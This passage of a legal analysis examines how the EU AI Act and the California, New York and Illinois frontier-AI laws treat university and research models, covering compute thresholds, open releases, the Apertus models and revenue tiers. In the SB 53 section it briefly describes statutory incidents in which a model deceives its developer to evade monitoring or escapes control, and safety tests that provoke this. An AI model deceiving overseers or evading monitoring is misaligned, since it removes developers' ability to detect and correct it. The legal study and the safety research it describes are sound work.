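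Recital 109 is more helpful to universities. Under it, people who develop or use models for scientific research do not need to comply with the GPAI duties, although it encourages them to do so voluntarily. Unlike the exception in Article 3(63), this one has no time limit, so a university could argue that it remains exempt after uploading a model. However, no article contains such an exemption, and a recital cannot create one. A court could still use the recital to interpret unclear terms in the articles, including the important phrase "commercial activity".

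### How large a model has to be

The Act does not specify how general a general-purpose model must be. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and intends to follow its own guidelines.

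By the usual rule of thumb, training a 1-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens reaches the threshold of 10^23 operations, as does training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^21 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold.

The compute threshold is only an indication. In the Commission's examples, a weather-forecasting model trained with 10^24 operations is outside the rules because it does not generate language or images. A model trained with the same amount of compute only to transcribe speech is also outside them because it performs a narrow set of tasks. Many large scientific models will fall outside the rules for one of these reasons. A model below the threshold can still be covered if it is unusually versatile, but the Commission treats that as exceptional.

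The threshold in the consultation draft was 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). In a footnote, the Commission says it raised the figure because it considered several of its reference models that had used less than 10^23 operations "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". Academic groups and research non-profits had trained these models purely for research.

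The higher threshold therefore works partly as a research exemption based on size. A university with a larger model could cite the footnote as evidence that the Commission does not see non-commercial research models as its target. That argument has some force, but the Commission chose to raise the threshold rather than exempt such models explicitly. The higher threshold also applies to everyone, so a start-up selling access to a model trained with 5 × 10^22 operations benefits too.

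The Act itself sets a second threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but must comply while the Commission considers the case.

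Developers can leave tests of the finished model, and exploratory experiments whose only product was knowledge, out of the count towards the higher threshold. A laboratory that tries twenty training methods on small models before its main run can therefore exclude those trials, provided it does not build their results into the final model.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, which can be before training ends. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(63), under which the model is not yet a GPAI model. A university that intends to release its model would be wise to notify, but one that intends to keep it in the laboratory could reasonably argue that the definition does not cover it.

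### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many researchers start from a model that somebody else has trained. The Commission considers them providers of the modified model only if they change it significantly, which normally means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

If a company trained an open model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, a university would have to train it on roughly another 5 trillion to reach a third of the original training compute. A group that fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens of legal texts uses one five-thousandth of that additional amount.

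The limit is much lower if the company has kept its training compute secret and the university cannot estimate it. It is then a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for a model without systemic risk. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would reach this limit at about 80 billion tokens. Few academic fine-tuning projects would use that much compute, but one that adapts a model to a new language might. Researchers therefore have more freedom when they build on well-documented models.

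A group that modifies a model enough to become a provider has to document only its own changes and new data. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet that threshold at present.

### Whether an upload ends the exemption

In a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Wernick and Meding argue that the Act conflicts with their field's publishing habits. If an author follows a conference's advice to release a model and uploads it to Hugging Face or GitHub, the most popular sites for sharing models and code, the author may lose the exemption.

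The main obstacle to relying on the research exception when uploading a model is that Article 3(63) covers only what happens before the model is placed on the market. Uploading a model may place it on the market, even if the upload is also part of the research. A researcher could argue that it is, because uploading is standard practice and helps other scientists start the next study. But under a dictionary definition, research is systematic investigation, which a researcher can finish without uploading anything.

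The Commission's guidelines give several examples of placing a model on the market, including uploading it to a public repository for download, offering it through a cloud service and putting it behind a chatbot on a website. The provider is whoever uploads the model, not the site that hosts it. If a consortium releases a model, its coordinator is usually the provider, so one university could be responsible for the other members' work as well as its own.

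Hermanns and colleagues stress that the rules also apply to models from outside the EU if developers put them on the EU market. A professor in Toronto who uploads a large model without restricting access in Europe could therefore count as a provider. According to Wernick and Meding, ICML's research ethics rules already require authors to comply with the AI Act.

But the examples in the guidelines do not settle whether a university's upload is commercial. They show which technical routes count, but none involves a university or any other non-commercial developer. The Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment under the Act's definitions, which require supply "in the course of a commercial activity".

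The conflict with conference norms is also less severe than Wernick and Meding sometimes suggest. In their conclusion they write that researchers are "required" to publish models, but in describing the conferences they use the word "encourage". An author who is worried about the Act can usually still publish the paper and keep the model private, though other scientists will find the results harder to check. The GPAI duties apply only to the small share of research models above the size threshold. Uploading a smaller model raises problems mainly when it is part of a high-risk system, such as software that marks exams, and the rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

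Sharing a model privately is safer than publishing it but still carries some legal risk. If a university gives a model to a company that wants to build a product on it, the Commission would probably regard the transfer as placing the model on the market, since it treats the first supply to a downstream developer that way. Sending the same files to another university for a joint experiment looks much less like commercial supply.

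### What makes an activity commercial

A university's best defence is that it does not upload models "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guidelines refer readers to its Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of that phrase.

As Wernick and Meding summarise it, the Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Authorities should consider how regularly the supplier provides the goods, the nature of the products, and the supplier's type and intentions. A non-profit can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count as commercial.

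Under these factors, the extreme cases are fairly clear. A doctoral student who uploads one model with a paper, never updates it and offers no support is like the charity in the Blue Guide. A university institute that releases a new version every six months, helps companies install it and hopes to attract industrial funding looks much more like a business. The answer is less clear for the many groups that release models regularly for scientific reasons and know that companies use them.

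Wernick and Meding favour reading "commercial" broadly to include professional activity in general. They argue that the Act would lose much of its purpose if it excluded non-commercial public bodies, because it protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and many high-risk uses, such as policing and border control, belong to government. They also note that the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. Finally, they point out that the Act exempts personal, non-professional use only for deployers, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exempt any providers on that ground.

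The argument about public bodies is weaker than it looks, because an organisation can also become a provider by putting a system into service, which the Act defines without requiring commercial activity. A police force that builds a face-recognition system for its own use meets that definition. The Act could therefore apply to government systems even if "commercial" had its ordinary, narrow meaning.

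The argument is weaker still for GPAI models, where the duties concern documentation, copyright and, for the largest models, systemic risk. A narrow reading would exempt some free academic releases but leave almost every major developer covered. Recital 109 also supports the narrow reading, since it shows that lawmakers wanted to spare people who develop models for scientific research. Under the broad reading, the recital would have little effect after a model's release.

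A narrow reading, however, would create an incentive for regulatory arbitrage. A company could fund a university to train and release a model, then build products on it, and neither would have to follow the GPAI rules for the original model. The company would still have duties as the provider of any high-risk products. A court that applied the Blue Guide's factors carefully could catch many of these arrangements by looking at who paid for the model and why. A university with no such partner would have a good case, but no precedent to cite.

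### Freedom of science and unfinished products

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of science. Wernick and Meding argue that this alone does not keep academic publishing outside the AI Act, because lawmakers already protected scientific freedom through the Act's exceptions, which do not cover publication. This is a good answer to the claim that the Charter overrides the Act. But EU courts also interpret unclear legislation in light of the Charter, so a judge unsure whether an upload was commercial might rely on freedom of science to find that it was not.

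Another possible defence is that product law covers finished products, and a research model isn't one. Wernick and Meding accept that most of the Act's rules target industry. But they reply that the Act also protects people's rights, and that a finished AI system is hard to define because some systems keep adapting after release.

The Commission treats a GPAI model as the same model from the start of its main training run through all later development by the same provider. The duties depend on when others can first get the model, and nothing in the guidelines or the definition makes them depend on whether the developer thinks it is finished. Calling an upload a "research preview" would therefore do little by itself to change those duties.

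A dangerous model is dangerous whoever publishes it, so there may be a case for regulating research releases. Wernick and Meding agree that scientific freedom has limits, but they argue that the Act's duties for manufacturers are a poor way to find the few academic models that nobody should release. This is largely right for GPAI models trained with under 10^25 operations, since a provider can meet every duty and still publish a model that helps people write malware.

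### What an open-source release removes

Universities that do count as providers can avoid some duties by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence. They then do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that want to build on the model. If they are outside the EU, they also do not have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that two duties remain: the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for opt-outs, and must publish a summary of the content used in training.

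The rules require less documentation from providers of open models because anyone can inspect those models. The copyright duties still apply because a provider can publish a model without revealing what it was trained on.

The Commission interprets the conditions strictly. Everyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the provider must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence may contain proportionate restrictions to prevent serious danger to safety or fundamental rights, but it may not limit the number of users. A university that lets academics use a model for free but charges companies has monetised it and loses the exemption.

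A licence that allows only research use also disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption. Such a licence is good evidence that an upload is scientific and not commercial, and Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers might label their work this way to limit their liability. But if an authority decides that the upload was commercial anyway, the university cannot rely on the exemption and must provide all the documentation. An open licence reduces the duties but encourages companies to use the model, which makes the release look more commercial.

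The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Above 10^25 operations, a provider has the full set of duties however open the model is. The Act has a broader open-source exclusion for AI systems, as distinct from models, but it does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited practices. Wernick and Meding also suggest publishing a model without the interface that would make it a system. This may help with the high-risk rules, but it does not help with the GPAI rules, which apply to the model itself.

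### Apertus, a university model above the threshold

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus language models in September 2025, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages.

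Training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb. That is 63 times the threshold for a GPAI model (10^23) and a little under two-thirds of the threshold for systemic risk (10^25). The developers' own estimate, which counts the model's main operations individually, is slightly higher at 6.74 × 10^24. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the actual figure were 30% higher than the developers' estimate, it would be about 8.8 × 10^24, still below the systemic-risk threshold. The smaller model took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations by the rule of thumb, which also exceeds the GPAI threshold.

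The margin below the systemic-risk threshold is not very wide. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^25 floating-point operations after training on about 24 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2026, ACL version) reports that the team originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and later extended the run to 15 trillion. Another extension of 6 trillion would have brought the total to 21 trillion, and a somewhat larger one would have brought a public university project under rules written mainly for the largest AI companies.

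Apertus is probably on the EU market, although it was developed in Switzerland, which is not a member state. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face. The Swiss AI Initiative's *About Apertus* describes the model as a building block for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools, and its licence allows commercial use. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner and, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, was among the first to deploy the model on its own AI platform.

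An authority applying the Blue Guide's factors would have good reason to treat the universities as providers, because they clearly want businesses to use the model and they maintain it with a commercial partner. The universities could still argue that they did not act commercially, since they are public institutions, they give the model away, and the project's technical lead has described it as "built for the public good". The exclusion for purely scientific AI would not help them, because research was never the model's only purpose.

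If they are providers, the open licence should exempt them from about half of the basic duties. The table compares each duty with what they did.

| Duty | Does an open-source release remove it? | What the Apertus team did |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Published a detailed technical report and the training code |
| Information for developers who build on the model | Yes | Published instructions, model weights and tools for fine-tuning |
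| Representative in the EU | Yes | No need for one if the exemption applies |
| Copyright policy that respects opt-outs | No | Removed material from websites that block AI crawlers |
| Public summary of training content | No | Described the sources and published scripts for rebuilding the dataset |

The Apertus team's work on copyright went furthest. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. Most developers who check these files do so only when they collect the text. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million largest English-language sources in its web data and the million largest in other languages. If a site blocked any one of a list of AI crawlers, the team removed all its pages from the data, including copies that others had made as early as 2013.

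The filters removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The team also changed the training so that the model did not learn to predict a random 2% of tokens, which makes it much less likely to reproduce long passages word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues intended the filters to satisfy the AI Act's rules on data, so the Act influenced the model's design before release, when the research exception still applied.

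It is less certain whether Apertus met the public summary requirement. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025, only weeks before the Apertus release. The Apertus documentation contains far more detail than a summary needs, but publishing hundreds of gigabytes of scripts and data does not necessarily mean that the provider completed the template. If a missing form is the only shortcoming, a small team could correct it quickly.

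Apertus was also released about a month too late to qualify for extra time to comply. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

Apertus shows that a public research project can publish a model above the threshold and take the rules seriously, but it doesn't show that an ordinary research group could do the same. The main training run used about 6 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models) on one of the world's most powerful public supercomputers. Two of the project's listed advisers work for Vischer, a Swiss law firm. A group with that much computing power can usually get legal advice, which partly supports the Commission's decision to use a threshold. A group that gets free computing time for one large experiment may not be able to.

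### Enforcement and signs of a chilling effect

The Commission could not enforce the GPAI duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to withdraw them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any organisation with a turnover below €500 million.

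The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria and prepared their documents. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which implies that some recipients had only smaller models and that the office is not looking only at the largest developers.

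No university is publicly known to have received a request or a fine. The AI Office has limited capacity for such cases. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. Wernick and Meding think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority.

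The office can also learn of cases through the channels it has opened for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other people's models. A start-up whose product depends on a university's model could complain that the university never published a training summary. A copyright owner who recognises their work in a model's output might also object.

Wernick and Meding worry less about fines than about models going unreleased out of caution. They expect university lawyers to advise against releasing a model when the rules are unclear, and think researchers at companies are especially likely to hold back. They say the Act has a more than 50% chance of influencing research. Their evidence is the GDPR, which caused problems for medical research that became apparent only gradually. They cite a study in which about one in six doctors said they were very familiar with the GDPR's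 rules, well after it had become law.

The comparison makes a chilling effect plausible, but "influence" is a broad term. It would include Apertus, whose developers filtered their data with the Act in mind and then published everything. Wernick and Meding do not identify a model that researchers withheld because of the Act, and no such case is publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because a group that decides not to upload a model rarely announces it. Testing for the effect would require asking researchers and university lawyers directly, or comparing how often papers from Europe and elsewhere come with a model above the threshold.

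## SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: revenue thresholds and a university exemption, 2025–2026

The EU's rules mostly affect a university with a large language model when it uploads the model. In California and New York, its duties can begin with training, as they would have under SB 1047, but only if training takes more than 10^26 operations, about 15 times as many as the larger Apertus model took. Both states also reserve most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York exempts some universities altogether.

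### Two tiers of developer in California

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, mostly requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, to follow those plans and to report safety incidents to the state. It does not require a shutdown procedure or forbid the release of dangerous models.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

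A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified model, with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer |
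| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Let safety staff report catastrophic dangers without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Every frontier developer |
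| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year | Large developers only |
| Add summaries of risk assessments, and of outside evaluators' part in them, to the transparency report | Large developers only |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers only |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large developers only |

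SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them, and a judge can order the developer to stop and to pay their legal fees.

SB 53's definitions leave some room for research on frontier models. Giving a third party access to a model does not count as deploying it if the access is for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A company can therefore send an unreleased model to an outside safety group for testing without first publishing a transparency report. Giving the same model to a biologist who wants to design proteins does count as deployment, because the primary purpose is biology. Early-access programmes are harder to classify. A company that lets 500 scientists use a model in their own work and collects their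 feedback could call this evaluation, though most of the scientists would probably say they were using the model.

The definition of a critical safety incident also exempts some experiments. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The exception applies to the one that does not, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Safety researchers often tempt a model to disable its own monitoring, and without the exception their employer might have to report every successful experiment. The exception does not cover a model that does the same thing while writing ordinary code.

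SB 53 has no exemption for universities, although its first finding describes the state's public and private universities as "remarkable". It does offer them a second plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. A consortium must report on the plan by 1 January 2027, but, as in SB 1047, only if the Legislature funds it.

California's Department of Technology has the same deadline for its first annual review of the law's definitions. It must recommend whether to change them so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers, a broader category than those with high revenue. It must consult academics, among others, and prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can check. The department can only make recommendations, so any new threshold would require new legislation.

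### New York's change of test

New York initially used a different measure of size, spending on computing power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature in June 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models.

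The bill also counted a much cheaper model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities.

The duties were stricter than California's. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation or compliance with the law. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

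Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. According to Pozza, Scott and White, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's entire text with one modelled on SB 53. It adopted California's two thresholds and dropped the cost tests, the distillation rule and the ban on risky deployment.

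The RAISE Act still differs from SB 53 in some ways. It requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours and has no whistleblower rules. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

### Who can use New York's exemption

The amended law exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" to the extent that they are engaged in "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". The exemption in the 2025 bill was broader, covering accredited universities anywhere and any academic research.

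Because of the first change, a university in Massachusetts or California that trains a frontier model has no exemption if the model operates in New York. The second change could affect departments at the same university differently. A computer science department that trains a frontier model to study how such models learn is doing research on AI models. If the chemistry department then uses the model to look for new catalysts, its work is academic research but not obviously research "regarding" AI models. A court might accept it as part of the same project, particularly if the chemists were also testing how well the model worked, but the question would not have arisen under the old wording.

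The RAISE Act also exempts the Empire AI consortium and its associated institute. Through the consortium, New York universities and research institutes share a state-backed supercomputer. The exemption is not limited to academic research, but it covers only the consortium and the institute, so a start-up that rented time on the consortium's machines could not rely on it.

*New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, January 2026), published before the amendment passed, reported that universities were exempt only if they did not transfer the intellectual property to a commercial entity. Under the 2025 bill, however, a university that made such a transfer kept its exemption for its own research. If a developer transferred full rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties that came with that status.

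The amended text has no such clause. It mentions a transfer of ownership only as a reason for a large developer to renew its disclosure statement. A university that gives or sells a model to a company therefore keeps its exemption for the research it has done. But the exemption applies only "to the extent" of the research, and a sale is not research, so the university might have to publish a transparency report when it hands the model over.

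### A university that passes the threshold

A private university in California that trained a model above 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer from the first day of training. It might also be a large frontier developer, because SB 53 counts all gross revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, and many research universities take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. It would then have to publish a framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, and it could face fines. The university could argue that grants and donations are not "gross revenues", a term the law does not define, but revenue from a big teaching hospital might put it over $500 million anyway.

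The law is less clear about public universities. SB 53 applies to a "person" but does not define the term in its chapter on frontier models. New York limits the term to nongovernmental bodies, as SB 1047 would have, so a state university may be outside the RAISE Act whether or not it is doing research.

A private university in New York could train the same model without duties under state law, provided it limited itself to research on AI. If it uploaded the model with a paper, it would be unclear, as in the EU, whether publishing is part of research. New York's phrase "to the extent" at least allows the experiments to stay exempt when a commercial licence is not.

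The New York exemption has no effect on California's law. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California and may therefore apply to developers elsewhere. A New York university that let Californians download its frontier model could have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, even though New York exempts it. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it could also have to meet SB 53's other requirements for large developers.

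### Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model

A university that fine-tunes a company's frontier model is almost certainly outside both laws. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the university has not used 10^26 operations. Both laws count the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so the modified model could be a frontier model even though the university did little of the work. But that rule is better read as stopping a developer from dividing one large run of its own into several small ones.

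If the university then publishes its version, nobody has to write a transparency report on it. The company's report on the original model will not describe what the university changed. This is convenient for academics, but it also means that someone who removes a frontier model's safeguards by fine-tuning has no duties under either law.

A company that gives a university access to a model mainly for evaluation has not deployed it. If the access is for researchers to fine-tune the model to predict crop yields, the company probably has deployed it and must publish its report by the time access begins.

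### A spin-out that receives a university's model

Suppose a New York university trains a frontier model for research and transfers it to a company its professors founded. The company did not train the model or start its training, so it is not a frontier developer under either state's law. It can sell access to the model without publishing a transparency report or reporting safety incidents. It could also train the model further, as long as it used less than 10^26 operations of its own.

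The 2025 New York bill would have treated the company as a large developer if the university's computing costs were high enough and the university transferred all its rights to the model. The clause would not have applied if the university kept a modest right to use the model for teaching, but it did cover a full transfer, which the amended law does not.

New York could still require a transparency report from the university for the sale, because the university trained a frontier model and selling it is not research. It is less certain whether the university would have to report an incident two years later, because the law requires a frontier developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and by then the model belongs to the company.

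If a company paid a university to train a model that the company had always meant to take over, New York could argue that the two trained it together, because the state's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". In California, the attorney general might argue that the company "initiated" the training by commissioning it. Both arguments are untested, and they are strongest when the company existed before the training began. A real spin-out is usually formed afterward.

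A spin-out would rarely have $500 million in revenue at first, so even if it counted as a frontier developer, it would have only the basic duties. But if the university controlled it, the two would be affiliates, and the university's revenue would count towards the company's total.

### A frontier laboratory without revenue

A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors, spends most of it on computing power and sells nothing is a frontier developer in both states once it starts a large enough training run. Money from selling shares is capital, not revenue, so the laboratory's gross revenue is close to zero and it is not a large frontier developer.

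Such a laboratory has very few duties under either law while its model is unreleased. It must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in California it must also comply with whistleblower protections. Neither law sets a civil penalty for breaching these duties. The laboratory does not need a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it does not have to publish how it protects unreleased models from theft or send either state summaries of the risks from internal use.

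Calling itself a research organisation doesn't change the laboratory's duties either. A laboratory with the same funding and experiments but $600 million in sales would have the full set of duties.

Whether a laboratory counts as a large frontier developer can depend on where its money comes from. Non-profits normally record donations as revenue, so a laboratory that received $3 billion in gifts could qualify, while one that raised $3 billion from shareholders would not. Nothing in either law suggests that lawmakers intended this result, and a court might read "gross revenues" to mean income from business.

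A backer's revenue can move the laboratory into the higher tier only if the two are affiliates, which requires control. A technology company with $100 billion in revenue and 30% of the laboratory's shares may have great influence over the laboratory without controlling it, in which case the company's revenue does not count.

The threshold also takes effect with a delay because it is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year. If the laboratory launches a product in January 2027 and earns $2 billion by December, it stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2028. It could serve millions of customers during that year without publishing a framework.

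### A large developer's unreleased model

A company with revenue above $500 million has extensive duties even for models it uses only internally, and it cannot avoid them by calling the work research. Its published framework must explain how the company reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models against theft, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

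The company then has to follow the framework, and California can fine it for failing to. The company also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company choose that other schedule, while in New York the oversight office within the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it.

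The company does not publish a transparency report until it releases the model, so the public may not know that the model exists. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from their public records laws. New York goes further than California by barring a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

The company must summarise "any assessment", so the reporting duty depends on what it has chosen to assess. A company with a vague framework could carry out few assessments and send short summaries. It could not skip the subject entirely, because both laws require the framework to address it, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the tests or lets the state forbid a dangerous use. Even so, state officials should receive regular information about internal models from the largest companies, but no regular reports from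 the laboratory without revenue.

### What revenue measures

In SB 53's findings, California's Legislature explained that it created the higher tier to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Large companies have lawyers and compliance staff, but a start-up has to hire them or take employees away from other work.

Revenue is also a practical test because a company knows last year's figure on 1 January, before it trains anything, and auditors can check it. The cost of a training run is easier to dispute, since a developer with its own chips has to estimate what the same computing power would have cost in the cloud. A company is also unlikely to stay under the revenue threshold on purpose, since that would mean turning away hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid writing a safety framework.

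But the test applies only to developers already above 10^26 operations, and hardly any of them can be small at present. SB 1047's two thresholds implied a price of $100 million for a training run of that size, and even a quarter of that is $25 million. A company that can spend that much on one training run can also afford to hire a few people to write a framework. The argument about small firms will become stronger as computing gets cheaper.

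The main objection to revenue thresholds is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A laboratory with no customers can train a model that is as good at designing pathogens as a rival's best-selling one. The unreleased model may be more worrying, since nobody outside the laboratory has used it and found its faults. The Legislature partly conceded the point in another finding, which warns that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need further legislation.

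New York's abandoned test would have handled some of these cases better, because spending on training is an imperfect guide to danger but a better one than sales unrelated to AI. Under the 2025 bill, a laboratory that had spent $400 million on computing power for frontier models would have been a large developer, whatever it earned. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales that trained one frontier model for $60 million would have had no duties, but is now in the higher tier.

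The old test also had a drawback, because it placed no duties on developers below it. The amended law makes every developer above 10^26 operations report incidents and describe its models at release. New York therefore no longer imposes the full duties on rich laboratories without revenue, but it now imposes basic duties on developers with cheaper models. That would be a reasonable exchange if the basic duties carried penalties, but they do not, so the state has to rely on voluntary compliance from the developers it knows least about.

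California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds is especially odd for universities. An academic group that trained a frontier model could face every duty because hospital revenue puts its university over the revenue threshold, while a company that only trains frontier models could face almost none. This is unlikely while universities remain far below the compute threshold. California could fix the problem by counting only revenue from AI, but then a conglomerate with a new AI laboratory would also face fewer duties. A university exemption like New York's would be more precise.

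### Illinois and other states

Illinois became the third state with a frontier-model law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and New York's. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. The audits and the framework requirement start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

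The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a person in almost the same way as New York's law but does not include its university exemption. Illinois did help researchers by adding the word "researching" to its rule on third-party access. A developer does not "deploy" a model by giving a third party access mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it. A linguist studying how an unreleased model represents grammar is researching the model, even if California might not consider the work evaluation. A biologist using a model to design proteins still would not qualify, because the research has to be about the model.

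Under this clause, the company doesn't have to publish a report before it shares the model. The linguist never had any duties, but academics benefit if companies become more willing to give them early access.

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts before Illinois acted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state proposals up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice became law. New York's retreat from its 2025 bill fits that pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Only New York exempts universities, so the laws set no common standard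 for them.

### Federal pre-emption

Under pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump called for a single federal standard that November and signed an executive order on a national AI framework in December (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

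The order provides for an AI Litigation Task Force and has the Commerce Department identify state laws that the administration considers a problem, but it did not cancel any state law. National Law Review predicted that the task force would argue that the RAISE Act interferes with interstate commerce or violates free speech by forcing companies to disclose their safety protocols. It also predicted that such cases would take years, and stressed that New York can enforce its law unless a court blocks it.

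In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more detailed federal proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would adopt much of the state laws' structure and require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors. For three years, it would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still enforce laws on what happens after release.

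The Future of Privacy Forum expects the pre-emption clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. Their rules on development would probably be hard to separate from their rules on distribution. A duty to assess an unreleased model concerns development, a requirement for a transparency report at release looks more like a rule about distribution, and a framework covers both.

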